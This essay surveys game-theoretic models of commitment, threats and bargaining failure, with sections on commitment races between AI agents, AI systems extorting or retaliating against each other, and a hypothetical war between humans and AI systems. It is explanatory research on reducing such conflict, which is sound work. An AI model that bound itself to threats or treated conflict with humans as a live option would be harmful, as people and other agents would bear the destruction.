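*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargaining in which larger concessions carry larger penalties and the parties can try again after a failed round. Suppose B has demanded 50, loses one further point for each point it concedes, and gets nothing from a failed round. If A demands 60, B can accept 40, lose 10 for conceding 10 points, and keep 30. If A demands 80, B would get 20 but lose 30, so it refuses. B would refuse any demand above 75, so A strengthens B's commitment by asking for too much. Dutta finds that parties agree immediately if they would never pass up a deal that is better for both. Otherwise, they may go through rounds of extreme demands that gradually soften.

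This restraint depends on at least one side being able to back down. If both sides are bound by contracts or weapons that will act whatever their owners later prefer, neither can concede, however moderate the other's demand. Full irrevocability therefore removes one of the main reasons to demand less.

### If one side can look first

The bargainers in these models choose their demands without seeing each other's. Miettinen reviews work by Li and by Chung and Wood in which conflict disappears when one side sees the other's attempt to commit before deciding whether to make its own. The side that goes first leaves the other just enough that it isn't worth risking a clash.

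In the example where attempts succeed 90% of the time, suppose A goes first and tries to commit to 95. B expects 9.5 from staying flexible and about 9 from trying to commit to everything, so B stays flexible and A expects 89.5. Even B does slightly better than the 8.5 it would expect if both had chosen without seeing the other's choice. B needs to know only what A attempted, not whether the attempt succeeded.

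But B has to see A's exact demand. Miettinen points out that the severe conflict returns if B's observation is noisy in such a way that any demand could produce any reading. If B expects A to demand 95, B will attribute a reading of 100 to error. A can then raise its demand to 100 without affecting B's behaviour, and B knows this, so B can no longer count on A to leave it anything. Theorists have debated how much a small amount of noise should matter, but the result is worrying for agents that have to infer each other's commitments from imperfect evidence.

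Larger groups have another way to avoid deadlock if they don't require everyone's consent. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, find that when everyone must consent, more parties mean longer delays. If the consent of all but one is enough, the delay vanishes, because the others can leave out whoever has made the most aggressive commitment, which is impossible with only two parties.

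### Commitment races between AI agents

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI agents that choose purely by expected consequences may be under pressure to bind themselves as early as possible. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and it will usually give in to credible commitments it already knows about. Timing therefore matters less than whether the other agent knows about the commitment when it makes its own decision. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Friday without having heard of it, A gains nothing from having committed first. But an agent that can predict another's decisions may be influenced by a commitment before anyone has announced it.

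In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish bullies, and discover years later that they define bullying differently. Suppose two such systems, A and B, are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A has adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B the Nash standard, A will claim 67, B will claim 50, and each will treat the other's claim as extortion. Both are then bound to retaliate, although either standard would have been a reasonable one to agree on.

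Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may bind themselves before they are wise enough to see this problem, because each does better individually by committing sooner, even though they would do better as a group if they all thought for longer. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler case in its 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements (changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finishes checking.

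How often this happens depends on how long verification takes relative to the period in which the AIs might commit. Suppose each AI picks a random moment within 30 days and commits then unless it has already verified a commitment by the other. If verification takes a day, both commit with probability 1 − (29/30)², or 6.6%. If a race shortens the period to two days, the probability rises to 75%. Cutting verification to an hour would lower it to about 4%, but it would return to 75% if the AIs responded by shortening the period to two hours.

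### Do capable agents have to hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents face little real time pressure to commit. An agent can take its time as long as it commits before reading the other side's commitment and before its reasoning becomes too long for others to simulate.

This deals with haste but deliberately makes both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, so the post's author also proposes a way to make clashes less destructive. Suppose each side demands 51 out of 100. Each commits to destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49, plus another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment increases the other until both sides are left with 47, so together they lose 6 points instead of 100. Without the extra half points, an agent could demand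 70 at little risk, because it would still keep 49 if the other side demanded 51.

The losses grow quickly with larger demands. Two demands of 60 leave each side with 20, and two demands of 67 leave them with nothing. In the dispute over computing power, A would end up with about 33 units and B with about 17, so half of the computing power would survive. The scheme also needs a punishment that comes in small, measurable amounts. A contract that moves money might provide this, but most weapons can't control the damage they do as precisely as half a point.

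The post's author found a possibly fatal flaw within days of publishing it. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, to yield to anyone who became committed before learning that the exception existed. The exception avoids some fights and seems to have no downside, since it can't encourage people who don't know about it. But if capable agents all adopt it for this reason, an agent that rushed into a commitment without thinking will win after all.

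A reader suggested that agents should refuse unfair ultimatums even from something that can no longer change its mind, to punish the earlier decision to create it. This could work if the creators foresaw the refusal, but otherwise the refusal starts the conflict it was meant to deter.

### Yielding to whoever came first

Another remedy is to make commitments conditional, for example "if I came second, I yield". Miettinen cites work by Kalai and colleagues showing that when commitments can depend on one another, a very wide range of outcomes can be stable, including efficient ones. Agents may still settle on an inefficient one.

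The clause works only if both sides know who came second. During the verification gap in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, each AI may think it was first. A shared ledger that timestamps every commitment could settle this if both AIs check it before acting and their commitments still allow them to yield. Recognizing a clash is harder. Chicken has only two moves, but a commitment to punish bullying and a commitment to defend a border may look compatible until a particular incident occurs. The clause also makes being first more valuable, which could intensify the race to commit.

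A more sophisticated agent could make its demand depend on the other's program, for example by demanding everything if it can prove that the other would give in and otherwise insisting on half. Two agents with this policy would settle for half each, assuming neither can find that proof. But if one of them meets an agent locked into demanding 70, they fight.

### A period for second thoughts

Commitments could also be tentative at first. Suppose the two drivers in a game of chicken can bind themselves only through a shared ledger, and every commitment takes a minute to become final. A enters a commitment to go straight, and B does the same a second later, before seeing A's. Both now have nearly a minute to notice the clash. Under the ledger's rules, only the later party can make its final decision depend on the other's. So B submits a sealed instruction to cancel its commitment if A keeps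 its own. A keeps its commitment, so the ledger cancels B's, and B swerves.

The instructions have to stay sealed until the minute is over. If A could prove immediately that it would never cancel, agents would race to prove this first. A might still get around the rule by publicly hiring a reliable go-between to submit the decision on its behalf. Everybody also has to use the ledger. An agent that can bind itself by some other means gains an advantage over those that wait, and the agents most able to do this have the least reason to accept the rules. Even if everyone complies, no threat is fully credible until its tentative period ends. A minute's delay would matter little in a wage dispute but could defeat the purpose of a threat meant to stop an attack already under way.

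Agents can also commit in stages, leaving most of the decision until they know more. If A and B each commit early to accepting no less than 40, their commitments are compatible and 20 points remain to bargain over. An agent could also commit its successor to a standard of fairness instead of a number. These early commitments protect against the worst exploitation with less risk of a clash, although two standards can still conflict, as in the dispute over computing power.

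Staged commitment also lets agents choose what to learn and when. Suppose A wants to adopt a complicated conditional policy but can't yet prove to B that it has done so. Until it can, B may lock in a high demand, expecting A to find out and adapt. A can discourage this by visibly closing the channel through which it would find out. But B can close its own channel for the same reason, and then neither can see the other's commitment before making its own. In the earlier example with a 90% success rate, an agent that looks and yields expects 9.5 points, while two agents that choose blind expect 8.5 each. Keeping the channel open therefore gains an agent only one point, even though it prevents an 81% chance of conflict.

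## Models of private information: misjudging how far the other side will go

Conflict can also start when only one side commits itself and every sensor works, because the committed side may ask for more than the other is willing to give up. In Crawford's model, each side's private information was its cost of backing down, but here it is its cost of fighting, which the other side can only guess at.

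In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen. War destroys things that both sides value, so they would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would have produced. In his example, two people can either divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting gives each an even chance of winning the $100 but costs each $20, so it is worth $30 to each. Both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. Such deals always exist if the prize can be divided, neither side likes gambling, and both know the odds. Fearon argues that many familiar explanations of war, such as the lack of a world government, don't explain why the two sides fail to reach these deals.

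Fearon gives two main answers. One is that a side may not trust the other to keep a deal. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A promise that Stalin could not break might have helped prevent that war, so a commitment device can sometimes remove a cause of conflict. The other answer is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to misrepresent them.

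### How much to demand from an opponent of unknown resolve

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A irrevocably commits to taking a share x, and a fight follows automatically if B refuses. Each side would win the fight with probability 0.5. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by an amount c, which B knows. A knows only that c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4.

B gets 1 − x by giving in and 0.5 − c on average by fighting, so it fights if c is less than x − 0.5. For any demand between 0.5 and 0.9, the chance of a fight is therefore (x − 0.5)/0.4. A gets x if B gives in, and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average if B fights. A's average payoff is

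x(0.9 − x)/0.4 + 0.4(x − 0.5)/0.4 = (1.3x − x² − 0.2)/0.4.

This is highest when 1.3 − 2x = 0, so A should demand 65%. B then fights if its cost is below 0.15, which happens 37.5% of the time.

A stops there because the expected gain from one more percentage point would only equal the expected loss. The extra point would give A 0.01 more in the 62.5% of cases where B gives in, an expected gain of 0.00625. It would also make a fight 2.5 percentage points more likely, and a fight leaves A 0.25 worse off than a settlement, so the expected loss is also 0.00625.

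A could avoid all risk by demanding half, which B would accept whatever its losses from fighting. Demanding 65% raises A's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.556 and lowers B's from 0.5 to 0.378. B loses about twice as much as A gains, and fighting destroys the difference.

A lowers its demand only gradually as its own losses from fighting rise. If it had no such losses, it would demand 70% and end up in a fight half the time. It would settle for the safe demand only if those losses reached 0.4, the most that B could lose. Fearon proves that for a wide range of beliefs about B's losses, some risk of war remains whenever A's own losses are low enough.

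Better information about B would help more. If A knew that B's cost was between 0.1 and 0.3, A's best demand would be 60%, which B would always accept. The average cost would be the same as before and A still wouldn't know the exact figure, but halving the range of uncertainty would remove the conflict.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance determines whether war occurs when they are met. In the example, A makes the same demand every time, and a fight breaks out only if B's cost happens to be low. Someone who studied such a fight afterwards might find that A had made no mistake.

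### Why A cannot simply ask

B could tell A its cost before A makes a demand. But if A demanded less from opponents who claimed low costs, every opponent would make that claim. Fearon shows that free announcements therefore leave the demand and the risk of war unchanged, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random.

An announcement is more informative if it is backed by an action that a less resolute party would be unwilling to take. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad, and making public promises that would be politically damaging to break. These signals can also increase the danger. Mobilization, for example, may be convincing because it creates a real risk of war, which a resolute state fears less than an irresolute one does.

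### What an irrevocable demand prevents A from learning

If B could refuse without starting a fight, A could infer from a refusal that B's cost was probably below 0.15. A would then want to lower its demand to 52.5%. If B had answered the first demand without expecting a second, the lower demand would reduce the overall chance of a fight from 37.5% to about 6%. But B can foresee the lower demand, so it may refuse the 65% demand even if its cost is high.

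Economists have studied the same problem for a seller who can keep cutting the price. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, explains that if the seller can make offers quickly and can't commit to a price, buyers wait for the next cut. Under fairly general conditions, the price then falls almost at once to about the lowest amount any buyer would pay. For A, this would mean demanding little more than half. Irrevocability helps A by stopping B from waiting, but it also stops A from correcting a demand that was too high.

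A revocable demand doesn't guarantee peace. Wolitzky describes work in which buyers can leave for something else of value. The seller then keeps the price high, and the buyers who won't pay it leave immediately. B's equivalent of leaving is to start the fight. Being able to lower the demand therefore helps only if B is willing to wait for a lower one.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargaining in which both sides can wait. Each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type that will never accept less than a fixed share. A flexible bargainer can pretend to be stubborn and hope that the other side gives in first. This produces a war of attrition, in which each side loses by waiting and the first to concede accepts the other's terms.

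Suppose both sides demand 60% of a prize, each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and a day's delay reduces the value of a settlement by 1%. A side that could concede and take 40% now loses 0.4% of the prize by waiting a day, but gains an extra 20% of the prize if the other side concedes. It is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding when the other side has a 2% chance of conceding each day. In equilibrium, both sides concede at this rate.

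As the days pass without a concession, each side looks more likely to be stubborn. The probability starts at 1%, reaches 10% after about 115 days, and reaches 100% after about 230. Every flexible bargainer has conceded by then, so if neither side has, both are stubborn and neither ever gets anything.

With these numbers, two stubborn sides meet only once in 10,000 negotiations. But a flexible side expects 40% of the prize, less than the 50% it would get from an immediate equal split. Delay therefore uses up about a fifth of the prize, mostly in disputes between two flexible sides pretending to be stubborn.

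A reputation for stubbornness can be very valuable. If B had a 10% chance of being stubborn and A still had 1%, A would concede immediately 90% of the time. Making a more modest demand also helps a bargainer, because the other side then gains less by holding out. Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare, provided bargainers can choose from a wide enough range of demands. The model fits real negotiations only partly. Wolitzky notes that studies of union contracts and online sales find more compromise than the model predicts.

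Widespread commitment devices would make stubborn types much more common. If half of all agents were irrevocably bound to demand 60%, a quarter of all meetings would be between two bound agents. Waiting would not help these pairs, because it can reveal that an agent is bound but can't release it. And if a weapon fires at the first refusal, there is no time to learn anything.

### When a real commitment looks like a bluff

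Flexible agents that imitate committed ones also make real commitments harder to believe. On the first day of the war of attrition, a stubborn agent's opponent believes there is a 99% chance that the agent is flexible.

Suppose some states with coastal batteries have left the guns unloaded. With the earlier figures, crossing the line gains the neighbour 10 and adds 94 to its expected loss if the guns are loaded, so it should comply only if it thinks there is at least a 10.6% chance that they are. If only one battery in 20 is loaded, a neighbour that knows this will cross. If the battery it faces is loaded, the threat will probably be carried out and harm both sides, even though the neighbour reasoned correctly from what it knew.

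With the 10,000-point weapon, a 0.1% chance that the threat is real would be enough to deter the neighbour. A threatener that expects to be doubted therefore has a reason to choose a bigger weapon than it would otherwise need, which makes each false positive more harmful.

States have also mistaken real resolve for bluffing. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had already dismissed such warnings, writing that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon argues that German leaders gave the warnings little weight because Russia had a reason to make them whether or not it would fight. Germany's chancellor also hid his government's position by pretending to support British proposals for a conference, so Britain's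 foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

Japan's strength was similarly hard for Russia to judge in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan and believed it would not dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff estimated a 50 percent chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately, partly because Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. States seldom reveal this kind of information, because an enemy that learns it can prepare.

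### Commitments seen through noise

Besides misjudging what a party is willing or able to do, the other side may be unable to see clearly whether that party has bound itself at all. According to *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995), even slight noise in what the other side observes eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Huck and Müller (1998) tested this claim in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* with a game like the one below. The leader commits to an aggressive or a moderate action, and the follower then gives way or holds out. The leader's payoff is listed first.

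| | Follower gives way | Follower holds out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader is aggressive** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is moderate** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, it gives way to an aggressive leader and holds out against a moderate one. The leader therefore chooses to be aggressive and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Suppose the follower sees the wrong action 1% of the time. As with the noisy demands that Miettinen describes, a follower that is certain of aggression will dismiss any other reading as an error, so the leader can get 6.40 by being moderate. In the only stable outcome where neither side chooses at random, the leader is moderate and the follower holds out whatever it sees. Similarly, a state with an expensive battery is tempted to save money by leaving the guns empty once its neighbour is certain they are loaded.

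Van Damme and Hurkens reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If the leader is aggressive 99% of the time, a sign of moderation is as likely to be wrong as right. The follower can then always give way when it sees aggression and give way about half the time when it sees moderation. This is also an equilibrium, and the leader keeps nearly all of its advantage.

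The experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens's view. Huck and Müller had economics students play five rounds, each with a new partner. With 1% noise, the number of aggressive leaders rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Slight noise didn't destroy the value of commitment for these players, but more noise made them slower to use it.

Noise still causes some clashes in the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour. The worst outcome for both sides is an aggressive leader meeting a follower that holds out. This happens in about 0.5% of games with 1% noise and 5.6% with 10% noise.

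*The Fragility of Commitment* reports that if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader, payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. A follower that is already certain what the leader has done has no reason to pay to check, so the leader can safely do something else. Commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse 2024) also finds an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value when the follower can choose how precisely to observe.

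Abreu and Gul assume that stubborn types exist. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, ask whether a rational agent would choose to become stubborn if others could see its choice only through noise. They study an established firm that faces one potential rival after another. The firm has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan that specifies which rivals it will fight. Fighting a rival loses money, so it is worthwhile only if it deters later ones.

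By the last fight in such a plan, the rival has learned nothing about whether the firm is bound, because an unbound firm would have imitated a bound one until then. The rival knows that a bound firm is unlikely and that an unbound one would give in, so it enters. The bound firm now has to fight without deterring anyone, and would have done better to leave this fight out of its plan. The same reasoning applies to the fight before it, and so on, so every rival enters and nobody fights. But Adolph and Wolfstetter rule out plans that include random choices, and they acknowledge that allowing those choices might preserve the value of commitment.

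### Could AI agents prove their resolve?

Suppose opponents like B could prove their cost of fighting to A. Those with the lowest costs would do so first, to avoid an excessive demand. A would then assume that those who stayed silent had higher costs, which would give those with the next lowest costs a reason to prove theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until A took silence as a sign of high costs.

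The fights would stop, but A would take all the benefit. Once it knew c, A would demand 0.5 + c, leaving B with what it could have got by fighting. A's average payoff would rise from 0.556 to 0.7, and B's would fall from 0.378 to 0.3. B might therefore prefer to keep c hidden from A.

Disclosure can also expose B to attack. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could prove the strength of its army by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out and end up in a war that proof of its strength would have prevented.

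Di Giovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. Each agent submits a program that reveals its private information only if the other agent's program is bound to reveal its own and not to misuse what it learns. If the other agent submits a different program, the first program reveals nothing and punishes that agent. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, can then be an equilibrium if it gives each agent at least what it could secure while being punished.

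In the 65% example, the programs could agree to avoid the fight and give A 60% of the costs saved. A would average 0.58 and B 0.42, both better than under the irrevocable demand. But if B's cost were above about 0.32, B would prefer to stay silent and accept 35%, so the agreement needs a penalty for silence.

The theorem requires agents to be able to condition their actions on each other's programs, and to reveal private information in a way that they can't fake. They must also start from the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is. Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that current systems lacked such abilities. Their result also allows many outcomes, including inefficient ones, so agents still have to agree on which one to aim for. Because the arrangement relies on punishing any agent whose program doesn't match, an error in reading a program could cause a conflict.

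*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) gives reasons to expect the necessary information to be scarce. It focuses mainly on capability in a possible war between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, and the two sides would have no previous wars to learn from. They might fight with unfamiliar methods, have very different physical weaknesses and make decisions at very different speeds. AI systems are also hard to interpret and can behave unpredictably in new situations.

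This kind of uncertainty doesn't cause war by itself, since both sides might be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. In Fearon's $100 example, a deal exists unless the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%. Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems could disagree this much because they may analyse evidence differently and humans may be overconfident. Bluffing could also work better when nobody has a reliable estimate to check it against.

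Several of Goldstein's points apply to resolve as well. If nobody can interpret an AI system or predict what it will do in a new situation, others will struggle to tell how much loss it would accept before giving way. Two AI agents built in similar ways might judge each other better than humans could, but their owners would still have reasons to hide how much they were willing to lose.

Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, more research on interpreting AI systems, war games, and systems that analyse evidence in ways similar to human reasoning. These measures may be useful even if they fall well short of proof, since in the 65% example A only had to halve its uncertainty about B. But A has to learn about B's resolve, and a commitment device can prove only A's own resolve. In that example, B never doubted A's commitment, and the two still fought 37.5% of the time.

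## Models of partial commitment: how much credibility survives a way out

Few threats need to be completely credible to work. In the coastal battery example, crossing the line gains the neighbour only 10 points but adds 94 to its expected loss, so it would comply even if it expected the battery to hold its fire fairly often. This leaves the state room to build in an override.

Suppose an officer can stop the battery after the radar registers a crossing. She stops it with probability f when the alarm is false, and with probability t when a boat really has crossed. The neighbour complies if

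(d(1 − t) − α(1 − f))L ≥ g.

As before, the radar detects 95% of crossings and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, and the neighbour loses 100 from an execution. Suppose the officer recognizes nine false alarms in ten (f = 0.9) but also spares half of the real intruders (t = 0.5), perhaps because they have plausible excuses. The left side is then about 47, still well above 10, so the threat still deters. Mistaken executions fall from one a century to one every thousand years. Deterrence fails only if the officer spares more than about 89% of real intruders.

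A state that had chosen the smallest sufficient threat, about 10.7, would have no margin, so with this officer it would need a threat of about 21. But if carrying out the threat harms the state as much as it harms the neighbour, the state's losses from errors would still be only a fifth of what they were with the smaller threat and without the officer.

The override helps most with the 10,000-point weapon, which left the state 90 points a year worse off without one. An officer who stops the weapon in 99% of false alarms turns that loss into a gain of 9 points a year. She could also spare 99.8% of real intruders and the weapon would still deter crossings.

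In Schelling's lottery, the weapon fires on only some triggers. An officer improves on this only if she can tell the two kinds of alarm apart, and how much she adds depends on the difference between f and t. If they are equal, she is stopping alarms at random, which weakens the threat in the same proportion as it reduces errors.

### Disguise, mercy and lack of time

The neighbour has an incentive to close that gap. A skipper might transmit false positions so that his track looks like a radar fault. If the disguise always works, the officer stops the battery after 90% of real crossings too, the extra expected loss from crossing falls to 9.4, and the boats cross. A disguise that works 98% of the time is not quite enough. But a more discerning officer, who stops 99% of false alarms, is easier to exploit, because a disguise then needs to work only 81% of the time. The officer would do better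 to rely on evidence that the neighbour can't tamper with, such as a radar self-test, than on anything the boat transmits.

Mercy is a harder problem because firing after a crossing only adds to the state's losses. An officer who weighs only the state's interest in the case before her will therefore spare every intruder, so t equals 1 and the neighbour has no reason to comply. The example assumed that she spares only half, which requires something like orders she can't reinterpret or a penalty for stopping the guns.

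The officer's power to stop a launch protects against false alarms only if she has time to check them. If she needs twenty minutes to check an alarm and the battery fires after ten, the threat remains and the commitment is irrevocable in practice. She may instead stop every launch because she has no time to check any alarm, and then the neighbour has nothing to fear.

### Putting a price on the way out

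Economists have studied a similar problem in central banking. A government can raise employment through surprise inflation, because prices then rise faster than the wages workers have already agreed to, and firms hire more people. But workers come to expect this and demand higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. One remedy is to hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do, though such a banker will also do too little in a severe recession.

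In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann analysed a compromise in which the government can override the banker but suffers a loss if it does. After a small shock, the loss would outweigh the benefit of overriding, so the banker decides freely and the promise of low inflation stays credible. After an extreme shock, the government would accept the loss, and the banker, who knows this, gives way. Lohmann found that this arrangement does better than making the same banker fully independent, if the government can choose both the banker and the size of the loss.

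A penalty for stopping the battery could also give the officer a reason to let the guns fire, provided that firing by mistake hurts the state more than firing on a real intruder. Suppose the state loses 100 if it fires on an innocent boat, because other countries impose sanctions, and 40 if it fires on a real intruder. If it loses 60 by stopping the battery, it will do so to save an innocent boat but not an intruder. When the officer is unsure, she should stop the battery if she thinks the alarm is less than two-thirds likely to be genuine.

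Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain how large the penalty for using a way out should be. In their model, two governments have agreed to keep tariffs low, but domestic firms press for protection, and neither government knows how strong that pressure will be in future years. An escape clause lets a government raise tariffs temporarily, pay a penalty and then return to the agreement.

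Suppose that raising tariffs is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 20 in a crisis, and that the future of the treaty is worth 15. If the penalty for using the escape clause is 1, the government uses it every year and the treaty does little to restrain tariffs. If the penalty is 25, the government will abandon the treaty in a crisis, since it gains 20 and loses only 15. If the penalty is 8, the government complies in ordinary years, and in a crisis it pays the penalty and stays in the treaty.

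Trade law gives governments several ways out of their commitments, some costlier than others. Under the main escape clause of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a government had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation. Governments could restrict imports more cheaply through complaints of "dumping" (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). When Rosendorff and Milner wrote, governments had used the antidumping clause over 2,000 times since 1970.

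In their model, a government visibly pays the penalty to keep its reputation, so no outside authority has to collect it. The trade institution only has to verify the payment and tell the other members.

This arrangement is harder to use for a threat than for a treaty. A treaty partner is harmed when the other side escapes, so it watches for abuse. The target of a threat benefits when the threatener relents, so it would help hide this or pay for it. The neighbour would lose a boat worth 100 if the threat were carried out, so it could secretly refund the state's penalty of 60 and both would be better off. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem, since the seller could pay to have the buyer's bet cancelled. The penalty therefore has to be something the target can't refund, perhaps the officer's career.

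In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) gives another reason to make the penalty personal. He argues that a salary cut might lead the decision-maker to follow the best rule, whereas a cost that falls only on society as a whole won't.

The rules can require proof instead of setting a price for backing out. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, model a system in which governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but can exceed it only after a costly verification of their circumstances. Similarly, the officer might be free to delay the guns for ten minutes but need evidence of a fault to cancel the shot. The delay would help only if the boat couldn't use it to get away.

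### When people expect the exit to be used

A well-chosen penalty for backing out can still fail. Obstfeld studies governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but can devalue if they accept a political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages to protect themselves. Higher wages cause unemployment unless the government devalues, so, as the workers expected, it may devalue after a mild shock that it would otherwise have ignored. The same penalty can therefore lead either to a stable currency with rare devaluations or to an outcome far worse than an irrevocably fixed rate.

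The harm can occur even in years when nobody uses the exit. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy well. Its unemployment rate was 12% in 1989, compared with a European Community average of 9.6%, although he noted that its large public debt may also have contributed.

The battery could fail in the same way if individual skippers decide whether to cross. When one boat crosses, the state fires because it would rather lose 40 than accept a penalty of 60 for holding fire. But if every skipper expects mercy and twenty boats cross together, the state would lose 800 by firing at all of them, so it accepts the penalty and the skippers' expectation proves correct. A penalty above 800 would prevent this, but the state would then also fire on a single innocent boat rather than accept the penalty.

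### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat can also be credible if nobody has to decide to carry it out. Schelling notes that someone who says only that he *may* act usually admits that he still has a choice, and the other side will guess that he will choose not to act. The exception is when the threatener doesn't fully control the outcome.

In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver would never choose to crash, but at that speed he might crash anyway, and the hitchhiker can see this. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the driver would have no usable threat, because he would never go that fast.

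Suppose the state has no battery and instead sends patrol boats among the neighbour's fishing fleet. Each day there is a 2% chance of a collision that leads to a war in which each side loses 1,000. The neighbour gains 10 a day by staying but loses 20 a day on average, so it should leave. Unlike a single shot, this threat can be called off, since the danger ends when either side withdraws.

If the state has misjudged the neighbour, or if the fleet has trouble turning round, a day's delay brings a 2% chance of war. With an automatic weapon, the same misjudgment could make war certain. Schelling adds that this kind of threat stays credible even after it is ignored. A bluffer who fails to act loses credibility, but a day without incident among the patrol boats doesn't show that the next will be safe.

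The danger grows while each side waits for the other to leave, and after 30 days the chance of war is 45%. The state also starts running the risk before the neighbour has had any chance to comply, as the driver does when he accelerates. The threat works only because accidents happen. Schelling warns that too much safety may weaken it, so a state that trained its crews never to collide would give up the threat.

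### Keeping the demand but softening the breakdown

The safe Pareto improvements studied by the Center on Long-Term Risk make a failed threat less destructive, while both sides bargain as if the full damage were still at stake. One kind is a *surrogate goal*, something otherwise unimportant that an agent is built to care about so that others will target it with threats.

Suppose an AI agent manages the neighbour's fishing fleet, and the neighbour builds it to treat the deletion of a worthless file as slightly worse than the loss of a boat. The state can now threaten the file instead of the boats, and prefers to, because deleting a file takes fewer resources than firing the guns. The agent still complies, since it considers the threatened loss no smaller than before. But if the state carries out its threat because of a false alarm, it now deletes a worthless file instead of sinking a boat.

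The agent has to give in to threats against the file just as often as it would to threats against boats, or the state will go back to threatening boats. The state may also doubt that the agent cares about the file. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the target could compensate for this doubt by giving in just as readily to surrogate threats that are somewhat easier to carry out.

The other main kind is *simulated conflict*. If bargaining fails, the parties simulate the war they would have fought and accept the result. Single combat between champions was a rough precursor. The loser has a reason to fight for real, so this remedy itself requires a binding commitment to accept the result.

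In the earlier dispute where A commits itself to taking 65% of a prize, the two sides fight 37.5% of the time, and A averages 0.556 and B 0.378. Replacing each fight with a fair lottery for the prize, with no other changes, avoids any destruction and raises A's average to 0.594 and B's to 0.406.

But B now has a reason to change its behaviour. Giving in leaves B with 35%, while the lottery is worth 50% without the losses of a real fight. If B always refuses, each side averages 50%, which is less than A got when the fights were real. A should therefore accept simulated conflict only if B is bound to give in as often as it would if the fights were real.

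### When each side would accept the change

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when agents would accept this kind of change. Their agents submit programs that can read each other's code. Each program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy and may also contain a fallback. When two programs with fallbacks meet, they first compute the result of their ordinary strategies. If that result would be wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise, each follows its ordinary strategy.

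In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. If the assistants share a fallback, the meeting takes place in the third slot.

The argument that a fallback can't hurt an agent requires each agent to be certain that others won't bargain harder against it for having one. Under that assumption, a fallback changes nothing if the other program doesn't share it, and may benefit both sides if it does. DiGiovanni and colleagues think the assumption is plausible, because it would be odd to punish a program that behaves no differently towards you. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure, because agents may fear that judging others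 by detailed information would leave them open to exploitation. They may instead rely on crude signals, such as whether another agent uses fallbacks at all, and bargain harder against those that do.

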